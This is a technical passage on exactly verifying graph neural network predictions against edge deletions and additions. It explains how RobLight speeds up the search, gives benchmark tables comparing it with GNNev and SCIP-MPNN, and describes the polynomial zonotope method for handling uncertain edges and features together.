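RobLight gets much of its speed from using the structure of the network. A decision about one edge affects only nearby nodes, so RobLight stores and reuses the values for all other nodes. It also decides edges close to the target node first, because these have the largest effect on the prediction.

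For sums and means, RobLight tightens the bounds by multiplying each neighbour's values by the weights before adding the neighbours. Suppose an undecided neighbour has two hidden values, both exactly 1, with weights 1 and −1. Its contribution is 0 whether or not the edge exists. Adding first would allow each value to be 0 or 1 independently, giving a range of −1 to 1, whereas multiplying first gives exactly 0. This reordering does not work for maximum aggregation.

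Without any of these improvements, the average time on Cora with sum aggregation rose from 0.002 to 5.1 seconds on the tasks that all versions could solve. On the same tasks, the search took about $2^{0.29(F+1)}$ steps on average for $F$ fragile edges. A node with 20 fragile edges would need about 70 steps, compared with two million for the full search. Using the budget to tighten the bounds, which helped SCIP-MPNN a lot, made almost no difference here.

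Lu and colleagues tested networks with four layers of 32 hidden units against all rival classes, with a time limit of 300 seconds. The attacker could delete up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 edges, with equal local and global budgets. The table combines the results for all four budgets, and the times are averages over the solved tasks.

| Graph | Aggregation | Tasks | Solved by RobLight | Time | Solved by GNNev | Time |
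|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Sum | 10,832 | 10,826 | 0.22 s | 8,122 | 23 s |
| | Max | 10,832 | 10,813 | 0.36 s | 7,092 | 94 s |
| | Mean | 10,832 | 10,832 | 0.11 s | 7,473 | 24 s |
| Citeseer | Sum | 13,248 | 13,228 | 0.13 s | 12,367 | 15 s |
| | Max | 13,248 | 13,206 | 0.26 s | 11,020 | 71 s |
| | Mean | 13,248 | 13,234 | 0.09 s | 11,708 | 14 s |

RobLight also solved nearly all tasks on Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, three small graphs in which linked nodes often belong to different classes. In a separate comparison on Cora with four layers, one rival class and sum aggregation, RobLight solved 10,812 tasks, SCIP-MPNN 8,912 and GNNev 7,509. GNNev thus lost the lead it had over SCIP-MPNN at three layers, even though SCIP-MPNN now ran on the slower open-source solver. Each run had only 8 GB of memory, which may have limited GNNev.

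RobLight can also compute the largest number of deletions that a prediction survives. On Cora with sum aggregation, 580 of the 2,708 predictions changed after a single deletion, while 1,447 survived any number of deletions. The 1,447 include predictions for nodes with no incoming edges, which deletions cannot affect. The search ran out of time for 17 nodes.

For whole graphs, the attacker could add and delete undirected edges, and the networks had four layers of 16 units plus the final pooling step. The limit was 600 seconds. These are the results for sum aggregation against all rival classes:

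| Global and local budget | MUTAG: solved of 188 | MUTAG: robust | Enzymes: solved of 600 | Enzymes: robust | Enzymes: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 188 | 53 | 600 | 109 | 0.5 s |
| 2 and 1 | 188 | 2 | 596 | 24 | 5.1 s |
| 2 and 2 | 188 | 2 | 596 | 22 | 5.2 s |
| 5 and 1 | 188 | 1 | 587 | 3 | 2.2 s |
| 5 and 2 | 188 | 0 | 590 | 1 | 4.8 s |
| 5 and 5 | 188 | 0 | 587 | 1 | 4.4 s |

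With one rival class, RobLight solved all 1,128 MUTAG tasks in an average of 0.14 seconds each, while SCIP-MPNN solved 478 in an average of 129 seconds each. On Enzymes, RobLight solved 3,385 of 3,600 tasks and SCIP-MPNN solved 672. At budgets above one edge, nearly all the solved graphs were vulnerable, so these tests mostly measure how quickly a tool finds attacks. The 22 Enzymes graphs that were robust under a budget of two edges took an average of 54 seconds to solve.

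Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RobLight outperforms GNNev, but point out that solvers for mixed-integer programs can produce a proof record that another program can check, which RobLight cannot do. Such a record would be useful given Gurobi's errors on the earlier tests.

Lu and colleagues write that exact tools still have extremely limited scalability, and they know of none with reported results beyond four layers of 32 units. The policy-iteration certificate for PPNP can handle millions of fragile edges on Cora-ML, but no one has reported testing an exact tool for message-passing networks on a citation graph where the attacker may add any missing edge.

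### Uncertain edges and features together

The polynomial zonotopes of Ladner and colleagues handle edge and feature changes in one calculation, but give up exactness. Written out in full, such a set consists of all points

$$c+\sum_i\Big(\prod_k\alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big)g_i+\sum_j\beta_j\,g'_j,\qquad \alpha_k,\beta_j\in[-1,1].$$

Here $c$ is the centre of the set, the vectors $g_i$ and $g'_j$ are its generators, and $E$ contains whole-number exponents. Each factor $\alpha_k$ can stand for one uncertain quantity, such as an edge, and this quantity is the same one in every layer. The factors $\beta_j$ mostly account for approximation errors.

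The method represents an uncertain edge as a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, written as $w=0.5+0.5\alpha$. Because the same edge matters in two layers, the margin may contain a term such as $w-w^2$. Interval arithmetic treats $w$ and $w^2$ as independent and gives a range of −1 to 1. The polynomial form, $0.25-0.25\alpha^2$, preserves the dependence between layers and gives a tighter range of 0 to 0.25. This bound is still loose because it allows fractional edges, whereas the term is always 0 for a real edge, where $w$ is 0 or 1.

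The method also has to approximate $1/\sqrt d$ for every node with an uncertain degree. As with the activation functions, it fits a polynomial and adds the largest possible error. If the polynomial is a straight line, this error occurs either at an end of the degree's range or at one point given by a formula.

With $h$ uncertain edges, the matrix of propagation weights needs on the order of $h^3$ generators, and a network with $k$ message-passing steps needs on the order of $h^{3k}$ times the number required for the features and activations. This is polynomial in the number of edges but exponential in the number of steps. For two steps and ten edges, $h^{3k}$ is a million, while there are only 1,024 possible graphs. With two steps, and ignoring constants, $h^{3k}$ is smaller than the number of graphs once there are about 30 edges or more. The method can merge generators to save time, but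 this makes the bound looser.

The zonotope covers all graphs and all features at once, whereas listing the graphs would still require a separate feature certificate for each one if the features are uncertain too. Ladner and colleagues demonstrated the zonotope approach on three benchmark datasets with perturbed features and structure.

The exact tools SCIP-MPNN, GNNev and RobLight can limit the number of changed edges and return an attack when a prediction is not robust, but they do not cover a GCN with its usual degree weights. The zonotope method covers that model but cannot limit the number of changed edges.
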